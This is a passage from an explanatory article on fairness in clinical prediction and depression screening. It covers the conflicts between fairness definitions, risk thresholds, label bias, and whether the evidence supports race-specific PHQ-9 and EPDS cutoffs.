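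An invented example shows when race would help. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and White women, and 20% of each group have been depressed before. After giving birth, 30% of those women and 10% of the others become depressed. Medical records show the earlier depression for 90% of the White women who had it but only 50% of the Black women who did. The table shows the risk a model would learn for women whose records show no past depression. For the second row, suppose also that clinicians diagnose 90% of new cases in White women and 50% in Black women.

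| Outcome the model learns from | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, correctly identified in everyone | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Recorded diagnosis of depression | 9.4% | 6.1% |

In the first row, a race-aware model correctly gives Black women a slightly higher risk, whereas a race-blind model gives both groups 11.4%. In the second row, including race moves the estimate for Black women in the wrong direction, to half their true risk. Zink and colleagues accept that race may not improve predictions when a model learns from a biased label, so their argument supports adding race to a depression model only if its outcome comes from something like universal screening or research interviews, not from diagnoses.

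Wong and colleagues' models nearly meet that condition, because the hospital screened everyone and the models used race. But the team did not train a version without race, so the study can't show whether race improved the predictions.

Even under good conditions the benefit may be small. In the example, leaving out race changes each group's estimate by less than one percentage point. Race is also a crude measure of how complete a record is, because some Black women have seen the same doctor for years and some White women have rarely seen a doctor. The number of visits in the past two years would measure completeness more directly, and a nurse could ask each patient whether she has been depressed before.

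## When does the same threshold treat groups equally?

The postpartum depression models looked more or less fair depending on whether researchers compared how often each group was flagged, the share of cases missed or the share of alerts that were correct. Each comparison reflects a different idea of equal treatment. If depression is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect tool can meet all three standards at once, whichever cutoff a clinic chooses.

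### Three definitions of equal treatment

A tool has *equal positive rates* if it flags the same share of every group. It has *equal error rates* if, in every group, it misses the same share of ill people and wrongly flags the same share of well people (the *false positive rate*, or 100% minus specificity). It has *equal calibration* if people with the same score or predicted risk are equally likely to be ill, whatever their group.

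A single cutoff gives a clinic only a yes-or-no result, and the closest equivalent to equal calibration is then an equal positive predictive value (PPV). But Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score can be equally well calibrated in two groups and still have a different PPV in each, for example when patients above the cutoff in one group tend to have higher scores than those in the other.

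Equal positive rates make sense for jobs or university places, where the law may require them, but are hard to defend for depression if one group really has more of it. The choice between equal rates of missed cases and calibration depends on the tool's purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to further assessment, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. The PHQ-9 serves both purposes, since a total of 10 or more prompts a follow-up and the doctor also sees the number.

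### Why the definitions conflict

Let p be a group's base rate. Among N people, pN are ill, and the tool correctly flags sensitivity × pN of them. For each correct alert there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N people who are well gives:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that 20% of one group and 10% of another are depressed, and that the tool has a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in both. Among 100 people in the first group, the tool correctly flags 16 of the 20 who are depressed. Because half of the people it flags are not depressed, it also flags 16 of the other 80, which is a false positive rate of 20%. Among 100 people in the second group, it correctly flags 8 of the 10 who are depressed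 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 90, which is a false positive rate of about 9%.

The table shows the alternatives for 1,000 people in each group. The last three columns describe the second group, with sensitivity held at 80%.

| | 20% depressed | 10% depressed, equal PPV | 10% depressed, equal error rates | 10% depressed, equal positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 320 | 160 | 260 | 320 |
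| Depressed people found | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% | 31% | 25% |

Chouldechova published the formula during a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. The developer replied, also correctly, that high-risk scores were right about equally often for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If PPV and sensitivity had been equal for both groups, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

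Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for predicted risks before a threshold turns them into a yes or no. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average predicted risk for ill people in both groups, and the same average for well people in both groups.

If a model is calibrated in a group, the group's average predicted risk equals its base rate. Suppose that 20% of one group and 10% of another are ill, and that ill people have an average predicted risk of 60% in both. In the first group, ill people contribute 12 percentage points to the overall average of 20%. The other 8 points come from the 80% who are well, so their average predicted risk is 10%. In the second group, the same calculation gives well people an average of 4.4%. The averages for ill people and for well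 people can both match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with every ill person at 100% and every well person at 0%.

Equal positive rates also conflict with equal error rates. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups flags 32% of the first group and 26% of the second. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that, when base rates differ, only random selection satisfies both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of the three definitions conflict in this way.

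The conflict can be mild, though. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that when a model is calibrated for the population as a whole, the weighted sum of its gaps in calibration and in average predicted risk equals its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly illness is spread. That measure is the share of ill people who belong to one group minus the share of well people who do.

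For two groups of equal size with base rates of 20% and 10%, the measure is 67% − 47%, or 20 percentage points. With the 2023 survey rates of depressive episodes among White and Black adults, it is 9 points. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can reduce one kind of gap only by increasing another, while a more accurate model makes the total smaller. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

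### The best risk threshold

None of these definitions says how high a risk should be before a clinician acts. That depends on the consequences. Suppose that following up a positive screen does some harm to a person who is not depressed, such as worry, lost time or an unnecessary prescription, and brings some benefit to a person who is. For a patient whose chance of depression is r, the follow-up is worthwhile if r × benefit is greater than (1 − r) × harm. Rearranging gives:

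risk threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20. At that risk, there are four well people for every depressed one, and the harm to the four equals the benefit to the one. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the same numbers for a cancer test, where missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The approach goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their equations.

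The weights are a matter of judgment, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that they vary between clinicians and between patients. Liu and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their postpartum model below 50%, at 30%, because they assumed that follow-up would do little harm. But a 30% threshold implies that an unnecessary offer of support does 43% as much harm as a needed one does good, so it is too high if the harm really is minimal.

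If the estimated risks are accurate, and harm and benefit are the same for everyone, the best policy is a single risk threshold for all groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for decisions about detaining defendants before trial, and the reasoning carries over to medicine. Under any other rule, clinicians either follow up some people who can expect more harm than benefit or pass over some who can expect more benefit than harm. The paper also proves that the best way to achieve equal positive rates, or equal false positive rates, is to give each group its own risk threshold. When the groups' risks differ, separate thresholds generally make the overall result worse.

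### One risk threshold, two cutoffs

A single risk threshold can require different questionnaire cutoffs for different groups. In the invented example below, people in group B are more likely to be depressed than people in group A with the same score. The net benefit columns show the total effect of following up 100 people with that score, counting a benefit of 4 for each person who is depressed and a harm of 1 for each person who is not.

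| Score | Risk, group A | Net benefit, group A | Risk, group B | Net benefit, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | −40 | 0.21 | +5 |
| 9 | 0.16 | −20 | 0.27 | +35 |
| 10 | 0.21 | +5 | 0.34 | +70 |

At a risk threshold of 0.20, the score cutoff is 10 for group A and 8 for group B. A shared cutoff of 10 would deny follow-up to people in group B who score 9, even though they are at higher risk than people in group A who score 10 and receive it.

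Most of the gain comes from lowering group B's cutoff from 10 to 9, because follow-up at a score of 8 does barely more good than harm. A shared cutoff of 9 would achieve that gain without using race, but it would lose 20 units for every 100 people in group A who score 9. This cutoff would be better than a shared cutoff of 10 if the two groups were about the same size, but worse if group A were much larger.

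The table doesn't show why group B's risks are higher. At each score, the odds of depression in group B are about 1.9 times those in group A. This would be expected if the questionnaire worked identically in both groups and about 10% of group A and 18% of group B were depressed. But group B's risk at a score of 8 also equals group A's at a score of 10, which would be expected if the groups were equally depressed but people in group B scored two points lower at the same level of depression.

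Whether separate cutoffs are fair depends on which explanation is correct. If group B under-reports by two points and the base rates are equal, cutoffs of 10 for group A and 8 for group B make the groups equal by all three definitions. If only the base rates differ, a shared cutoff gives equal error rates, and separate cutoffs would make them unequal. With cutoffs of 10 and 8, the false positive rate would be 15% in group A and 26% in group B, based on Negeri and colleagues' figures for the PHQ-9.

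Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, find the same pattern for prediction models. If an illness produces the same signs in every group and only the base rate differs, a race-blind model has equal error rates but is not equally calibrated. The best possible race-aware model is calibrated in each group but has unequal error rates. So an auditor who sees unequal errors or unequal calibration can't conclude the model is faulty without knowing how the groups differ.

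### The effect of missed diagnoses

So far we have assumed that the risks are correct. Suppose instead that clinicians diagnose everyone who is depressed in group A but, at every score, only 60% of the depressed people in group B. The third column shows the risks a researcher would calculate from these diagnoses.

| Score | True risk, group B | Recorded risk, group B | Recorded risk, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
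| 8 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The computed cutoff for group B goes back up to 10, the same as for group A, even though a person in group B who scores 10 is over one and a half times as likely to be depressed as a person in group A with the same score. The recorded risks in the two groups are almost identical, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire is equally well calibrated for both groups and needs no adjustment.

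Missing a fairly small share of cases can change the computed cutoff. It is 8 if clinicians diagnose at least 95% of the depressed people in group B, but 9 if they diagnose between 74% and 95%. There is evidence that clinicians and interviewers miss depression more often in some groups, so when a study reports the same best cutoff for two groups, their risks may be equal, or unequal risks and unequal diagnosis may have cancelled out. If interviewers instead overdiagnose depression in one group, the computed cutoff for that group will be too low.

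Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Experiments with images show how label bias can mislead an audit. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted one group's labels in a set of face photographs, then measured how well a model outlined parts of the pictures. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between the groups appeared to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, but measured against the correct labels it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

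Another set of experiments suggests that using race can make missed diagnoses more damaging. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, then trained models on the medical images. Where the models could not easily tell the groups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned what the disease looks like mainly from the correct labels. The easier it was to tell the groups apart, the more accuracy fell for the group with the missing diagnoses. Race-specific cutoffs separate the groups completely, so each cutoff depends entirely on its own group's diagnoses.

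A clinic's own records may not contain the necessary diagnoses. If a clinic interviews only patients who score 10 or more, it never learns how many who score 8 or 9 are depressed, so it can't tell whether its cutoff is too high. Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* that models trained only on patients who reach the final stage of testing can misjudge everyone else's risks, especially in groups whose members reach that stage less often.

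### Unequal errors without unequal treatment

Even with perfect diagnoses and a single risk threshold, error rates will usually differ between groups. Suppose every patient has either a 10% or a 40% risk of depression, and a clinic follows up anyone above 20%. The lower-risk group has 800 patients at 10% risk and 200 at 40%. The higher-risk group has 500 at each level.

| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
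|---|---|---|
| Depressed people | 160 | 250 |
| Depressed people flagged | 80 (50%) | 200 (80%) |
| Well people flagged | 120 of 840 (14%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |

The clinic treats any two patients with the same risk in the same way, yet it misses half of the depressed people in one group and a fifth in the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends on what happens at the threshold, where a clinic decides whether a patient's risk is high enough to act on. Sensitivity and the false positive rate also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the clinic applies the same standard to everyone. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

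Equalizing error rates can also cause many more false alarms. To find 80% of the depressed people in the lower-risk group, the clinic would have to flag another 480 people whose risk is only 10%. This would find 48 more cases and raise 432 more false alarms, or nine per case. A clinic that sets its risk threshold at 20% accepts at most four false alarms per case.

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues make the same argument with data from a large American lung cancer screening trial. They estimated each participant's risk of lung cancer and applied a recommended threshold of 2% for a screening scan.

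| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 2% threshold | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| People with lung cancer missed at 2% | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold needed to miss about 15% in every group | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Threshold needed to flag 62% of every group | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Equalizing positive rates would deny scans to Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who can expect to benefit, and recommend scans to Hispanic and Asian people whose risk is too low to justify the harms. Which groups would be screened too little or too much varies by disease. In the diabetes example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a single threshold flags 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients.

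Coots and colleagues also criticise researchers who want to relax the smoking history that Black people need to qualify for a lung scan. The current US guideline requires 20 "pack-years" of smoking, and it misses more Black than White people with lung cancer. Their criticism is less convincing because 20 pack-years is a smoking cutoff, similar to a cutoff on a questionnaire, and not a risk threshold. If Black smokers have a higher risk at the same number of pack-years, using the same risk threshold for everyone would require a lower smoking cutoff for them.

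Comparing error rates can also make a worse tool look fairer. Corbett-Davies and Goel started with a model that predicted violent reoffending about equally well for Black and White defendants (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75) but had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. When they discarded information about the Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal, but the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance.

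Calibration doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. A model that gave every patient in one group the group's average risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated for that group. With a threshold of 20%, it would flag none of them, however ill some of them were. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks judged Black loan applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances.

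A more direct test of equal treatment is to estimate the risk at which each group gets care. Sadhuka and colleagues did this with emergency department records from a Boston hospital. They estimated that the hospital admitted women to intensive care at a 5.1% risk of death and men at 4.5%, so women had to be slightly sicker to be admitted. The researchers call the difference small and say they can't determine its source from their model.

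### Why unequal errors can still matter

Supporters of equal error rates compare people who are ill. Two depressed people have the same need for help, but their chances of getting it are unequal if the clinic misses half of all cases in one person's group and a fifth in the other's. Elzayn and Goldin call the principle behind this argument horizontal equity, meaning that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike.

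A clinician doesn't yet know who is depressed and can act only on an estimate, but a health system can choose how much effort to put into improving that estimate. In the example with two kinds of patient, half of the depressed people in the lower-risk group look just like patients with a 10% risk. Lowering the threshold for that group would find some of them but also cause many false alarms. A better questionnaire or an extra question might find them with fewer false alarms.

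A high rate of missed cases can also be a sign that the risk estimates are wrong. Coots and colleagues assume that the lung cancer model estimates risk accurately for Hispanic participants, but a model that underestimated their risk would also miss many of their cancers. Unequal errors are therefore a good reason to check a tool's calibration and diagnoses in each group, even if they don't prove unfair treatment.

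Equal error rates between groups matter more when a resource is scarce. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish decisions where nearly everyone prefers one outcome, such as the allocation of scarce care, from decisions that balance benefit and harm for each patient. They apply fairness criteria mainly to the first kind. Screening that leads to a conversation with a nurse mostly involves benefit and harm to the patient being screened. But if the follow-up is the only psychiatric appointment that month, one patient's false alarm takes the appointment from someone else.

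Harm and benefit may also differ between groups, and then the best risk threshold differs too. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this as a possible reason for group-specific thresholds. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) provides a formula in which each group can have its own treatment effect and threshold.

If poor local services halved the benefit of follow-up for depressed people in group B, from 4 to 2, the risk threshold would rise to 0.33 and their cutoff would go back up from 8 to 10. Perversely, a group with worse treatment would also get less screening. But if cases that screening misses in group B are less likely to be found later, follow-up is worth more there and the threshold should be lower.

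### Race gaps at the threshold in chest X-rays

The largest test of whether racial gaps come from a model's ranking or from its threshold used chest X-rays. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models for detecting 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. They gave each model one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive images in a separate sample. Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race.

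| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. It caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. One would expect this if the scores ranked patients about equally well in both groups but were lower overall for Hispanic patients. Training on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not remove the gap in false positives.

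The study's 117 null results are weaker evidence of equal ranking than they appear, because the models all used the same patients and so are not independent tests. The tests could also easily have missed a moderate gap in ranking. At the first hospital, the median difference in AUC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.06, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.08 to be significant.

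The results also don't show that the shared threshold was unfair. Lotfinia and colleagues say that a significant difference does not make a model unfair, since one group may have more patients near the threshold. The gap in false positives remained significant in 88 models when they compared patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same type of X-ray, but these patients could still differ in other illnesses. The threshold was a cutoff on the model's score, not a risk threshold, so the study can't show whether the models treated patients with equal risks equally.

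Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds help. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested this in *KAISEN*, using simulated patients and 16 conditions, including depression. Separate thresholds reduced the gap in error rates between groups in all 48 tests. Recalibrating the predicted risks for each group reduced the gap in only 19, which fits the mathematical result that better calibration does not generally make error rates equal.

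## Do separate cutoffs find more cases of depression?

A lower cutoff for Black patients would find more cases of depression among them but also produce more false positives, as it would in any other group. The case for a race-specific cutoff therefore requires evidence that the best cutoff differs between racial groups. Some studies of Black and other minority patients have reported unusual best cutoffs, but most had no comparison group, and nearly all had too few depressed patients to estimate the best cutoff precisely.

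### Low-income mothers in American cities

Linda Chaudron and colleagues (2010) at the University of Rochester gave three depression questionnaires and a diagnostic interview to 198 low-income mothers at their babies' check-ups. More than half of the mothers met the criteria for depression at some point between two weeks and 14 months after the birth, according to Medical Xpress' *Low-income urban mothers have high rate of postpartum depression* (2010). The EPDS worked best with a cutoff of 9 for major depression and 7 for any depression, both lower than 11, the best cutoff in the 2020 meta-analysis by Levis, Negeri and colleagues. The Rochester team suggested that mothers who score two or three points below the usual cutoff may need follow-up.

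The cutoff of 7 is poor evidence of a racial difference, because people with milder depression score lower in every group. The cutoff of 9 for major depression is more interesting.

Darius Tandon and colleagues (2012) compared three questionnaires with structured interviews in low-income African American women enrolled in home-visiting programmes. Of the women who had major depression, the EPDS identified 81.5% at a cutoff of 13 and 88.9% at a cutoff of 11, without a steep fall in specificity. These percentages match 22 and 24 women out of 27, so the lower cutoff probably found two more cases.

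These figures don't suggest that 13 was too high for African American women in particular. A meta-analysis cited in *The Value of HPA Axis Hormones as Biomarkers for Screening* found that the EPDS had a sensitivity of 66% to 79% at that cutoff, depending on the type of interview. Tandon's figure is slightly above that range, although with only 27 cases the true value could be from about 63% to 92%. In the meta-analysis, lowering the cutoff to 9 raised sensitivity to between 88% and 95% but reduced specificity from at least 90% to between 71% and 78%. If finding more cases justifies the additional false positives, a lower cutoff may be justified for all mothers.

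### Race, poverty or setting

Neither American study included White mothers with similar incomes from the same clinics or programmes, so neither can show whether race, poverty or the setting explains its result. The conclusion of Chaudron's paper, as quoted by Postpartum Progress, refers to "low-income, black, postpartum mothers", while the Medical Xpress report on the study refers to low-income urban mothers. A clinic that attributed the result to race would lower the cutoff for a well-off Black mother but not for a poor White one, and a clinic that attributed it to poverty would do the opposite.

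The high rate of depression in Chaudron's sample could by itself justify a low cutoff, because the same score means a higher risk where depression is more common. That would be a reason to lower the cutoff for every mother at such a clinic, whatever her race.

Researchers have also found low cutoffs in groups they did not select by race. *Accuracy of Brief Screening Tools for Identifying Postpartum Depression Among Adolescent Mothers* (2013) reports on 106 first-time mothers in a depression prevention trial, who completed the EPDS and a diagnostic interview up to three times in the six months after birth. The best cutoff was again 9.

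Illness and the choice of interview also make cutoffs harder to compare. *Using latent variables to improve the management of depression among hemodialysis patients* covers 1,085 American dialysis patients, about three quarters of them Black. Researchers interviewed 173 of the patients with the MINI, a short structured diagnostic interview, and about 21 had depression. The best PHQ-9 cutoff was 8, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 74%. But dialysis can cause fatigue and changes in appetite, which count towards the PHQ-9 score. A version of the questionnaire adapted for dialysis patients had a best cutoff of 9.

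The type of diagnostic interview alone can change the best cutoff. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, note that the best PHQ-9 cutoff was 10 in studies that used semi-structured interviews and 8 in those that used fully structured ones. A researcher who compared Black patients from one kind of study with White patients from the other could easily mistake this difference for a racial one.

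The Pittsburgh study of new mothers, *Rates of Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder*, comes closest to a matched comparison. The researchers recruited Black and White women at the same hospital, used the same questionnaire, and trained the social workers who conducted the interviews to apply the diagnostic criteria consistently. The study includes 163 Black women with major depression, about six times as many as Tandon's. A positive screen meant much the same in both groups, but the team didn't interview women who scored below 10, who are the ones who would gain from a lower cutoff.

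### Comparisons within one study

In two European studies, researchers interviewed people from several ethnic groups across the whole range of scores. The larger one, *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, took place at an inner-city maternity service in south-east London. Researchers gave 545 women the EPDS and a semi-structured interview early in pregnancy. At the best cutoff, 13, sensitivity was 59% and specificity 94%. Accuracy did not clearly differ between five ethnic categories (p = 0.48) or five income categories (p = 0.14). It was better among the 40 women who used an interpreter, whereas a major language barrier would be expected to reduce it.

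The London result bears more directly on cutoffs than a simple comparison of AUCs would. The researchers assumed that women without depression had the same spread of scores in every category, so their test effectively compared the scores of depressed women. It would tend to detect a group whose depressed members scored unusually low, but it could not show whether false alarms were more common in some groups.

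However, the test was much weaker than you would expect from 545 interviews. Midwives first asked every woman two questions about low mood and loss of interest. The researchers interviewed 287 of the 906 women who answered yes to either question, but only 258 of the 9,057 who answered no to both. Each woman interviewed from the "no" group therefore represented about 35 women in the estimates. Only 17 of those interviewed from that group had depression, yet they accounted for 59% of the estimated cases. That averages three or four women in each of the five ethnic categories, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

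Sirpal, Haugen and colleagues (2016), in *Validation study of HSCL-10, HSCL-6, WHO-5 and 3-key questions*, compared four short questionnaires in 14- to 16-year-olds from general practices in Norway and Denmark. They interviewed 294 teenagers by telephone using the fully structured Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI). The minority group was 44 bilingual teenagers whose second language came from outside Europe.

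| Questionnaire | Best cutoff, minority | Best cutoff, majority | Sensitivity, minority | Sensitivity, majority | Specificity, minority | Specificity, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins checklist, 10 items | 16 | 16 | 81% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Hopkins checklist, 6 items | 11 | 9 | 82% | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| WHO-5 well-being index | 11 | 11 | 91% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Three key questions | 1 | 1 | 81% | 80% | 67% | 78.5% |

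Three of the four cutoffs were the same in both groups. On the six-item Hopkins checklist, the minority cutoff was two points higher, so a clinic using it would flag fewer minority teenagers than with the majority cutoff.

Neither the agreement nor the exception is strong evidence, because only 11 teenagers in the minority group, a quarter of it, had major depression. One teenager's result therefore changes the group's sensitivity by nine percentage points. Sirpal and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small, but argue that this matters less because each participant took both the questionnaires and the interview. Participants in almost every accuracy study take both the test and the reference assessment, and this doesn't make 11 cases more informative. Only 16% of the teenagers invited returned the questionnaires, so those who took part may also have been unusual.

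### Opposite shifts in the same patients

A common explanation for unusual cutoffs is that people in some cultures play down their distress. If so, their scores should be too low on every depression questionnaire. Zhang, Ting and colleagues (2015) found a less consistent pattern in *Measuring depression with CES-D in Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes*. They gave both the CES-D and the PHQ-9 to 545 patients in Hong Kong. Psychiatrists interviewed a random 97 of them with the MINI and found that 23 had major depression.

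| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES-D, usual cutoff of 16 | 91.3% | 60.8% | 152.1 |
| CES-D, recommended cutoff of 21 | 78.3% | 74.3% | 152.6 |
| PHQ-9, usual cutoff of 10 | 56.5% | 83.8% | 140.3 |
| PHQ-9, recommended cutoff of 7 | 82.6% | 73.0% | 155.6 |

The recommended CES-D cutoff was five points above the usual one, while the recommended PHQ-9 cutoff was three points below. A general tendency to hide or exaggerate depression can't explain both shifts, because the same people filled in both forms.

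The evidence for the higher CES-D cutoff is also very weak. The higher cutoff beats the usual cutoff of 16 by half a percentage point in combined accuracy. If one more of the 74 patients without depression had scored below 16, the usual cutoff would have done better. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of Chinese diabetes patients in Singapore, in which a cutoff of 16 had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 67.6%. The PHQ-9 result is stronger, since lowering the cutoff from 10 to 7 found six more of the 23 cases and added eight false alarms.

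The CES-D's four positive items, such as "I was happy", caused part of the problem. They contributed nearly half of the average total score, but patients' answers to them were unrelated to their other symptoms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a cultural emphasis on modesty and restraint makes Chinese patients reluctant to agree with them. Without the four items, a cutoff of 14 found one more case than the full questionnaire did at 21, with the same specificity. A clinic could drop the items for everyone instead of setting a separate cutoff for Chinese patients.

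The best cutoff can also vary by setting within one ethnic group. In a 2025 validation study of the PHQ-9 in Chinese psychiatric inpatients, the best cutoffs were higher than usual. Nearly 65% of the inpatients scored 15 or more, but only 44% had a depressive disorder as their main diagnosis. The researchers thought that depressive symptoms from other illnesses had raised the cutoffs. A single PHQ-9 cutoff for "Chinese patients" would have to work for both these inpatients and the diabetes patients in Hong Kong.

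### How small samples produce new cutoffs

Researchers usually pick the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then report how accurate the questionnaire was at that cutoff in the same sample. Both steps are risky when the sample contains only 20 or 30 depressed people, because a few unusual answers can change which cutoff has the highest sum.

Levis and colleagues measured the problem with the PHQ-9 data that Negeri and colleagues had pooled from 100 studies. They treated the participants as a complete population, in which the best cutoff was 8. It was 8 rather than 10 because they combined studies that had used different interviews, and because they left out the usual statistical weights. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people). Each sample represented a new study conducted to find the best cutoff. An earlier project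 had done the same with EPDS data from 13,255 people.

| | PHQ-9, samples of 100 | PHQ-9, samples of 1,000 | EPDS, samples of 100 | EPDS, samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of best cutoffs | 2 to 21 | 5 to 11 | 5 to 17 | 8 to 13 |
| Average overestimate of sensitivity | 6.4 points | 1.8 points | 7 points | 1 point |

Only 17% of the PHQ-9 samples of 100 people and 33% of those of 1,000 produced the true best cutoff, although 79% of the larger samples came within one point. Based on those percentages, two samples of 1,000 people from the same population would give different best cutoffs more than 60% of the time. If one sample were Black and the other White, a researcher could report a racial difference that did not exist.

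Sensitivity came out too high because each sample's cutoff was the one that best fit the few depressed people in it. When Levis and colleagues instead used a cutoff of 8 in every sample, average sensitivity and specificity were about right at every sample size.

Most published studies are near the small end of this range. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population.

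Chaudron's study is less vulnerable to this problem than the simulated samples of 200, because about half of its 198 participants were depressed, compared with about 20 people in a typical simulated sample. Even so, a cutoff of 9 is within the range of best EPDS cutoffs that chance produced in samples of 1,000. The simulation shows that an unusual cutoff from one small study is close to what one would expect if all groups had the same best cutoff, though it doesn't prove that they do.

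### Cutoffs for different cultures

Matthey (2022), in *Is Validating the Cutoff Score on Perinatal Mental Health Mood Screening Instruments*, asks whether different cultures need their own EPDS cutoffs. Published cutoffs range from 4 to 19. Those for women include 4 in Vietnam, 6 to 8 in Ethiopia, 9 in Nigeria, 11 in Denmark, 13 in the original English study and 14 in Malta. Two reviews that Matthey cites, of 37 and 11 validation studies, both concluded that one cutoff should not be used for every culture.

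Differences in how people report symptoms may explain some of this variation. The researchers who validated the EPDS in Vietnam suggested that Vietnamese people report physical symptoms more openly than psychological ones, and the EPDS leaves out most physical symptoms. A depressed woman could then have a low score. But the study counted some anxiety disorders as well as depression, which may also have lowered the best cutoff.

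Much of the remaining spread seems to come from chance and differing methods. The simulated EPDS samples of 100 people produced cutoffs from 5 to 17 without any cultural differences. Published cutoffs also vary widely between similar populations. For men, the best cutoff was 11 in England and 6 in Australia. Within India, Benjamin (2005), Desai (2011) and Fernandes (2011) found cutoffs of 9, 11 and 13 for women, each using a different language and diagnostic method.

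The evidence for a single cutoff isn't much stronger. Matthey lists about 22 studies that could support one, but many of them used the same score for every group because it was common or made comparisons easier, which doesn't show that the questionnaire works equally well in each group. One team used a cutoff of 13 for British mothers, Nigerian immigrants in Britain and mothers in Nigeria, without discussing an earlier Nigerian study that had recommended 9.

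Health services often use a single cutoff. Matthey's service in Sydney used 13 for all pregnant women, and Matthey describes a similar approach in Sweden. Denmark adopted the cutoff from its national validation study, then set up a group to decide what to do for women who don't speak Danish. Nobody has worked out how long a migrant must live in a country before its cutoff is right for her.

Even if every national cutoff were correct, they could not be combined into a cutoff for a race. Ethiopian and Nigerian immigrants would both count as Black in most American records, but the published cutoffs are 6 to 8 for Ethiopian women and 9 for Nigerian women. It is reasonable to validate each translation of a questionnaire, since translation can change an item's meaning, but that reason doesn't apply to Black and White Americans who read the same form in the same language.

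### What a convincing study would need

No study, even among those published in 2025 and 2026, appears to compare racial groups well enough to set separate cutoffs. Such a study would have to give every group the same interview and include enough people with low scores.

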